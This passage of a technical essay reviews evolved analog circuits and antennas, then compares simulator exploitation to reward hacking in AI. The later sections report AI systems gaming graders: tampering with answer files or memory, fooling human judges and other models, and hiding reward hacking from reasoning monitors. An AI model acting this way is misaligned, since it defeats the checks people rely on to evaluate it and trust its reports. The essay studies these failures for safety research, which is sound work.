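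The 16 elements of the fitness function included gain, bandwidth, stability, supply current, the small current drawn by the inputs, and the output voltage with no signal. Combining so many requirements favored a plain wire, which scores well on everything except gain because it adds no distortion or unwanted voltage. Almost any single change to the wire worsens its score. The group therefore gave a large reward for the first 10 dB of gain, which even one badly used transistor can provide. For most of the other elements, the program stopped rewarding improvement once a circuit reached the required level.

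One element tested whether the output had the right shape, whatever its size. If g is the ideal output and v is the actual one, the test circuit computed

direction cosine = ∫ g(t) v(t) dt / √(∫ g(t)² dt × ∫ v(t)² dt)

which is 1 when the two signals have the same shape. A separate element compared their sizes. The shape test is lenient by itself. If an amplifier clips a sine wave so badly that a square wave comes out, the direction cosine is still 0.90.

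In the first run, a core circuit appeared in generation 17 and persisted to the end. The program added transistors and current sources around it and met one requirement after another. The best circuit, from generation 120, met every requirement except supply current. It drew 30 mA, which is about 0.9 W with the ±15 V supplies of the test circuits. The group changed the penalty for supply current and ran the search again. The best circuit from the second run met every requirement except input current, which was 112 nA when it had to be below 80 nA.

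These circuits were tested much more thoroughly than the earlier ones, and each missed only one requirement, but they are still some way from a product. The first winner contains five ideal current sources, which deliver their current whatever the voltage. The published diagram of the LM124 also has current sources, but they range from 4 to 100 µA, while those in the evolved circuit range from 13.7 pA to 1.37 mA. Leakage across an ordinary circuit board can easily exceed 13.7 pA.

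McConaghy and Gielen credit this work with adding corners for operating conditions and, very roughly, for manufacturing, which is more than the 16 elements support. The elements include tests with different loads, but none at a different temperature or supply voltage or with different transistor models. Koza and colleagues describe those tests as necessary for real circuits and explain how each would multiply the computing time. They report only simulated results for the two amplifiers.

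### Evolved circuits that people have built

One human-competitive claim that includes hardware concerns Chua's circuit, which generates chaotic signals. The circuit was first proposed in 1984 and consists of two capacitors, an inductor, a resistor and a component called Chua's diode. A graph of the diode's current against its voltage has three straight segments with different slopes. Nobody sells the diode, so engineers make it from amplifiers and resistors or from transistors.

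Rák, Gandhi and Cserey (2009), in *Chua's Circuit Topology Evolution Using Genetic Algorithm*, evolved new versions of the circuit's diode. Judging directly whether a circuit is chaotic is difficult and slow, so they scored each candidate on its current-voltage curve. SPICE computed the curve at 1,000 to 2,000 points, using models of commercial amplifiers. The program added up how far the curve and its slope fell outside a band around their ideal values. Including the slope made the search faster and more accurate. The search started from a rough human design, and 63% of 22 runs succeeded.

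Rák and colleagues call the circuits human-competitive because their program found more than a dozen new versions in less than a day, while the literature contained only about a dozen after 24 years. This claim is about novelty and speed, and the new circuits are not obviously better. One has two amplifiers and 11 resistors, whereas a common hand-designed version has the same number of amplifiers and six resistors.

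The researchers built one evolved version on a breadboard, and the oscilloscope showed the three-segment curve and the double spiral typical of Chua's circuit. They give no numerical comparison with the simulation. They could also adjust one resistor between 0 and 2 kΩ, so the test shows that the circuit can be made chaotic, but not that SPICE predicted the right setting.

The other built circuits discussed so far come from different groups:

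| Evolved circuit | Built by | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua's circuit | Rák and colleagues | Breadboard | Right curve shape and chaotic signal |
| NAND/NOR gate | Stoica and colleagues | Dedicated chip | Much as simulated |
| AND gates | Stoica and colleagues | Programmable chip | One of the two presented worked |
| Voltage reference | Forsten | Separate components | Output 4% below simulation, large drift with temperature |
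| Two robust filters | Kim, Wong and Lipson | Separate components | Much as simulated, but output 4–9% low at low frequencies |

These results show that evolved circuits can work when built, but none of them comes from the six circuits that matched recent patents, or from an amplifier that had to meet as many requirements as a data sheet lists. The only dedicated chip in the table is a logic gate, which has to distinguish two voltage levels and can tolerate errors that would ruin a precise analog circuit. In 2005, McConaghy and Gielen still listed successful fabrication among the things circuits from genetic programming had yet to achieve.

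### Validation in recent circuit synthesis

Several recent search methods are much better than their predecessors at finding circuits, but their tests often include only simulations of the schematic under nominal conditions.

*SPECS*, published in 2026, evolves squaring, cubing, square-root and cube-root circuits, four of the functions for which Koza's group claimed human-competitive results in 1997. A circuit succeeds if its error at each of 21 test points is within 5% of the largest ideal output. In 50 runs per function, the success rates were 100% for squaring and cube roots, 92% for cubing and 90% for square roots. The search is much more reliable than an earlier method, which succeeded in only 22% of cube-root runs with the same number of simulations.

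The circuits have passed only nominal simulations. The transistors are SPICE's default models, which do not represent any particular commercial part and include no internal capacitance or series resistance. The input rises slowly, over 0.2 seconds, so the simulations barely test speed. The cubing circuit's largest ideal output is 15.6 mV, so the 5% tolerance is 0.78 mV. A temperature difference of 0.4 °C between two transistors can shift a junction voltage by that much. A good design might cancel such shifts, but nothing in these simulations favored designs that do.

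The score also ignores current and power. The program can use resistors as small as 1 Ω, and the score would not penalize one connected directly between the +15 V and −15 V supplies, where it would dissipate 900 W. There is no sign that the published winners contain anything like this. Their netlists are public, so an engineer could check every current with one short simulation.

Fifty runs of 3 million simulations for each of four functions make 600 million in total, six times as many designs as McConaghy and Gielen assumed in their estimate. Researchers used faster computers to repeat runs of a quick test, which is a sensible way to compare search algorithms. Testing every candidate at eight corners with ten random samples would have taken 48 billion simulations.

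*SPECS* also reports a comparison with GraCo, a program that builds a circuit one element at a time, much as a language model produces text one word at a time. GraCo can learn by reinforcement learning or by an evolutionary method, and the comparison used the evolutionary version because GraCo's developers had reported better results with it. It produced no successful circuit in five runs on any of the four functions. This result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, or about language models trained on existing circuits.

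Researchers have tested some reinforcement learning methods much more thoroughly, but on an easier problem. For example, the 2025 program from Kim, Park and colleagues tested its designs at many corners and with mismatch, but it chose only component sizes, for topologies that people had already designed. An autoregressive transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, generated the pixelated patch antennas in the 2026 work on algorithm-designed hardware. The researchers built and measured several of these antennas, which are single pieces of patterned metal and far cheaper to make than a chip.

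### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who reads that an evolved circuit matches a human invention can learn most of what matters by asking the following:

- Does the circuit have the same structure as the patented one, or does it only perform the same function? A shared structure brings a record of working hardware with it.
- Who chose the patented circuit's component values for the comparison, and did they optimize them for the same test as the evolved circuit's?
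- Which requirements on a commercial data sheet for this kind of circuit are missing from the fitness function?
- What current flows through each component, and how much power does it dissipate?
- Do the transistor models represent a part that someone sells or a process that a factory runs, and does the circuit stay within the range where those models are accurate?
- Are there ideal parts in the netlist, such as a picoampere current source or a gigaohm resistor, that no one could reproduce on a board or chip?
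- Did the researchers vary temperature, supply voltage, load and component matching after the search had finished, using samples that the search had not seen?
- How much of the design did people supply, for example as a fixed input stage or a starting circuit? This affects who deserves the credit, but a larger human contribution may well make the circuit more practical.
- How many runs did the researchers make, and did they count the failures?
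- If they built the circuit, how many copies did they make, what did they adjust by hand, and how far did each measured value differ from the simulated one?

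## What these cases show about optimizing proxies in AI

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on an automatic measure, much as an evolutionary algorithm keeps antennas that score well in a simulator. In both cases the score is a proxy for what the designers want. AI safety researchers call it "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Both terms are broader than simulator exploitation, because they also cover cases where the score leaves out a requirement. They have cited evolved circuits as examples since at least 2016, though not the circuits and antennas that are most informative about simulators.

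### The circuit stories that AI researchers repeat

The best-known case is an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002 and that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell in *AI Finds A Way*. An evolutionary algorithm set the switches on a board of transistors, and the goal was a steady oscillation at 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell had left out capacitors, which normally set the timing in such a circuit. Some high-scoring circuits amplified radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating steadily, with the board's tracks acting as an antenna. The fitness function rewarded any output, even noise, and sampled it for only 2 ms, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, over which the signal looked stable enough.

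*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cited the radio as an example of how genetic algorithms produce unexpected but formally correct solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers, chosen from 90 submissions. Also in 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming with 30 examples. The list had grown to about 60 by 2020, when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues published *Specification gaming*.

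The only circuit in Lehman and colleagues' collection is one that Adrian Thompson evolved on a programmable chip to tell two frequencies apart. It worked only at the laboratory's temperature, relied on peculiarities of that chip, and got worse when Thompson disabled elements that seemed disconnected. Lehman and colleagues list it among unexpected but valid solutions, not among exploited bugs. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list with entries up to 2021, includes Thompson's circuit and the radio but no antennas. Fourteen of its entries credit Lehman and colleagues, so a story that appears in both collections is only one piece of evidence.

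*AI Finds A Way*, the sequel to the 2018 collection, has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. The only evolved circuit it includes is again the radio, and it mentions evolved antennas only as a successful application that reached space.

None of these collections includes a circuit or antenna whose high score came from an error in a simulator. The radio and Thompson's circuit both ran on hardware, and an ordinary simulation would have left out the effects that made them work. The radio is a good example of a bad fitness test, and it shows that scoring on hardware does not remove the problem, but it isn't evidence of how often searches exploit simulators.

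Other anecdotes in the 2018 collection are much closer to the false VSWR in the F-5 antenna search. In one, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In another, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some candidates applied forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator, which recorded them as zero and gave those candidates a perfect score.

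### The argument by analogy

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements, usually people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that it can score new outputs without asking anyone. Other automated graders include test suites for code and language models used as judges. The argument from simulators to these graders can be put in four steps:

1. A simulator's score is a proxy for how a design will perform when built.
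2. A search that selects for this score finds designs that the simulator wrongly rates highly.
3. The score from a reward model or automated grader is also a proxy, for what people want from an AI system.
4. Training an AI system on that score will therefore find the grader's errors, and stronger optimization will find more of them.

A simulator is a proxy, and selection can find its errors, but this does not happen in every search. In Žaloudek and Sekanina's experiment, most of the NAND/NOR gates with perfect scores in the fast simulator failed in SPICE. But the antennas that Linden built showed no clear sign of exploitation, and neither did NASA's ST5 antenna. Selection favours an error only if the error differs between designs, raises the score, and occurs somewhere the search can reach.

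The anecdotes establish that exploitation can occur with many kinds of optimizer, simulator and score. They can't show how often it occurs, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking submissions, and people don't submit stories about searches that worked as expected.

The third step may understate the problem. NEC's equations come from physics and hold for many antennas that nobody has tested. A reward model learns its scores from examples, and little constrains its scores for outputs unlike those examples. Dharna and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. Paul Christiano, whose team ran the training, suggested that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. *The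 Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites earlier work in which language models produced text that reward models scored very highly but human raters scored badly.

### Learned simulators, between NEC and a reward model

Some engineers already optimize against a learned proxy called a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the results of a slower simulation. The neural network that predicted the behaviour of pixelated layouts for Doherty amplifiers is an example. Like a reward model, it has to generalize from a tiny sample of the possible designs, and a search can select for its mistakes. The difference is that the engineer can run the winning layout through the original field solver, then build it.

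The clearest published measurements of this problem come from a video game. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a level of the game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues recount that in early experiments the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which happens in the real game.

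Ha and Schmidhuber could make the network's predictions more or less random. They trained a controller at each setting and measured how many time steps it survived, on average, in the imitation and in the real game:

| Randomness setting | Survival in the imitation | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

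A player making random moves survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with the best simulated score did no better there than chance. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than this result, because only certain movements made them vanish. This result came from the lowest setting, where the imitation's monsters hardly ever shot, so almost any controller would have scored well.

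Extra randomness helped much as Jakobi's noise did for robots, by preventing controllers from relying on details of the imitation. The controller that did best in the real game was trained in an imitation harder than the game itself. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose the best setting only because they could test controllers in the real game.

### Pushing harder against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as optimization against a reward model increases. Collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

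One of their two methods, best-of-*n* sampling, closely resembles picking the best of *n* random antennas. The language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the choice shifts the distribution of answers, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, d = √KL

The gain in gold score closely followed the curve

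gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls, and it is back to zero at twice that distance. For 100 answers, d is 1.90, and for 10,000 it is 2.87. If a proxy's peak happened to be at 100 answers, choosing from 10,000 would keep only about 74% of the gain, even though the proxy's own score would be higher. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model itself changes to earn more reward, the last term was β × ln d instead of β × d.

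Larger proxy reward models gave better results, and the constants changed smoothly with their size. This is good evidence that overoptimization is a regular effect rather than a collection of odd incidents. The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model was also a neural network, so the experiment measured disagreement between two models and could not detect errors they shared.

Reward hacking is still common in much newer systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and others using it, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each run, a separate AI agent checked the evaluation function for known loopholes.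 It caught many common ones, but users still encountered others during the runs. The study gives no failure rate, so it can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

"Stronger optimization" can also mean a more capable optimizer instead of a longer search. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. *AI Finds A Way* gives an example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers trained an agent using a reward model based on a language model's judgement of progress, and it succeeded 40% of the time, better than any earlier method. They then found that the agent was using a trick that earlier algorithms had not found. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters on the screen change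 their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's test counted it as success.

Greater ability can also make an agent less likely to exploit a loophole. OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent that learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building one. It received the reward for the table, but the table was useless for making tools. A version that had first learned more reliable basic skills from human play didn't use this exploit. It could collect more reward by building a real table and going on to make tools. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model, and the larger one did not overoptimize more. The fourth step therefore holds when exploiting an error earns more reward than doing the task properly. A more capable optimizer will find more such errors, but it will also abandon exploits that earn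 little reward.

### What antenna engineers have that AI developers may lack

An engineer who doubts a simulated gain can build the antenna and measure it. Some AI tasks have an equally decisive test. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looked for large sets of points in a grid with no three on a line, and a short program can check any answer exactly. For other goals, such as honest advice on a subject the user doesn't understand, the usual test is human judgement, which is another proxy. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

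In engineering too, physical tests check only what they measure. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that controlled the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It held the plasma stable on the real machine, as intended, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put the structure under heavy strain. The physicists recognized the danger because they knew about a requirement that was missing from both the reward and the test, and they asked the team not to do it again.

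Reward models also have no equivalent of NEC's written limits on segment length and spacing. Developers can measure how much an output differs from the training data, but they can't tell from that alone whether the score is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues see the underlying problem with a simulator bug as a false assumption that the designer never thought to question. They expect such assumptions to become more common as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

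The simulator also stays the same throughout an antenna search, because a list of wire coordinates can't alter NEC. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes "reward gaming", in which a system exploits errors in the reward function, from "reward tampering", in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Tampering becomes possible when the candidates are programs. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that compared each candidate's output with the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the others received perfect scores. FunSearch produced a program that located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Running the evaluator where candidates can't reach it would prevent both cases but would not correct errors in the evaluator.

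Krakovna and colleagues note that developers can improve a reward model by collecting more human feedback on the outputs that exploit it and then retraining the model. This resembles patching an antenna simulator one fault at a time, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows how many faults are left.

Failure also does more harm outside the laboratory. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) observes that reward hacking inside a simulation may waste little more than the experimenter's time, and that researchers often fix it by changing the fitness function and trying again. An antenna that fails in a test chamber does similarly little harm. Developers of an AI system that already handles users' money or medical records may discover an exploit only when it causes damage.

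### Checks that become targets

Unlike antennas, evolved programs and trained models can behave differently when they are being measured. Charles Ofria, whose experiment appears in the 2018 collection, wanted to stop digital organisms (small self-copying programs) from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

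Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing fast programs there. Selection could produce this behavior without any program being aware of the test, because survival depended on passing it.

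Language models can even comment on a test. When Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a collection of unrelated documents, its Claude 3 Opus model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a test. The model still answered correctly, so this is evidence that a model can detect a test, but not that it behaves differently in one. Still, because a model may detect a test, its developer can't assume, as an engineer can with an antenna, that it will behave the same way in use.

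A check also loses value when the search uses it for selection, as happens when engineers retune an antenna in the second solver meant to verify it. In Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project, researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers and used a reward model to judge the answers. The search found some prompts that worked and others that caused the judge to label safe answers as unsafe. The team replaced the score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool. In another project, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments listing skills the code didn't use, and the second included those skills in its labels. Removing the comments before labelling solved the problem, because the labels then had to come from the code.

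Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing these signs too strongly produced models that still hacked their rewards but no longer revealed it in their reasoning. If a developer penalizes every shortcut a model mentions and the number of mentions falls by half, the developer can't tell from that number whether the model is taking fewer shortcuts or taking just as many and mentioning fewer. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

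Some tests make exploits easy to see. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score proves a violation. This check is more like a chamber measurement of an antenna than another grader's opinion is, but it covers only one narrow kind of cheating, and training on it would weaken it, as with any other check.

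A test kept out of training can still become less reliable if developers use it to select models. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of flawed models, and developers keep retraining until a model passes. If every version is flawed and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developers would learn more by finding out why the first version failed, and by saving a different test for the version they intend to release.
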